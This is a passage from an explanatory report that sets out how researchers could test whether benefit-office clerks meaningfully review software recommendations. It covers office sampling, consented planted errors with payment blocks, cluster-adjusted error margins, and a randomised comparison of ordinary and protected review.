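The first four checks test whether a competent clerk *can* overrule the software. An office could pass all four and fail the last two. Its lawyers might then argue, perhaps correctly, that it had met the wording of the duty, but the office would also have learned that its review protects nobody.

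#### Choosing the offices

The researchers start with the software company's full customer list, group the offices by size, and draw 40 at random. The ministry that funds the offices should send the invitations, since its request is harder to ignore. The researchers publish how many offices refused and calculate a range as above.

They then collect the previous six months of logs before clerks hear about the study, so that nobody could have changed their ordinary work for the researchers' benefit. Observers spend a week at each office, noting which documents clerks open and whom they ask for help. If the typical review lasts four seconds in the old logs and two minutes during the visit, the visit shows that clerks can spend longer on a review than they normally do.

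#### Planting errors with consent

Five clerks at each office agree to receive some invented claims over the next three months, without being told which claims are invented. Staff representatives approve the plan, managers never see individual results, and a technical block stops any letter or payment from going out for an invented claim. Each clerk gets ten invented claims with a wrong recommendation and ten with a correct one. Without the correct ones, a clerk who rejected every recommendation would get a perfect score.

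Planted errors should be rare. In a laboratory experiment published in 2005, Jeremy Wolfe, Todd Horowitz and Naomi Kenner found that people searching images for an object missed 30 per cent of targets when targets appeared in one image in 100, but only 7 per cent when they appeared in half. A clerk who reviews 21 claims a day would see about 1,260 in three months, so 20 invented claims would make up 1.6 per cent of the total.

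The 200 clerks would see 2,000 planted errors in total, but these aren't 2,000 independent tests, because clerks in the same office share a manager, a workload and habits. A standard correction is:

effective number = total ÷ (1 + (*m* − 1) × *r*)

Here *m* is the number of planted errors per office, and *r* measures how alike results within an office are, from 0 (no more alike than results from different offices) to 1 (identical). With *m* at 50 and *r* at 0.1, the effective number is 2,000 ÷ 5.9, or about 339. If clerks catch 60 per cent of the errors, the margin of error is about 5 percentage points, compared with 2 without the correction. Spreading the same 2,000 errors over 80 offices would reduce the margin to about 4 points.

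Clerks who know that test claims are coming will probably take more care than usual, so a poor result is more convincing than a good one.

#### Comparing the results for claimants

For one month, the software assigns real claims at random to ordinary review or to protected review, in which the clerk has 20 minutes and sees the payslips on screen. No claim gets less review than before. Experienced assessors then make a fresh decision on 1,000 claims from each group, without seeing the recommendation or the clerk's decision. Offices correct any mistakes the assessors find.

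The system stores its recommendations, so the researchers can also calculate how many decisions would have been wrong without review. Suppose the system is wrong on 10 per cent of claims, ordinary review leaves 9 per cent wrong, and protected review leaves 5 per cent wrong. Ordinary review would then remove a tenth of the errors and protected review half.

The threshold of half for planted errors is a judgement, since the law gives no number. But if clerks catch too few of the software's errors, review adds more errors than it removes. If the software is wrong on 10 per cent of claims and clerks overturn 3 per cent of its correct recommendations, the formula for errors after review shows that they must catch more than 27 per cent of its errors to reduce the total. The assessors should also check that planted errors are about as hard to spot as real ones, because every office would score well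 on obvious mistakes.

Together, the results show an office what to change. Clerks who do badly on closed claims, even with unlimited time, need training or a different job. If they do well on those but miss most planted errors at work, the office should check whether protected review helps. If it does, the caseload or the missing payslips probably caused the misses. If it doesn't, the recommendation itself may be swaying them, and the office could try hiding it until they have made a provisional decision.
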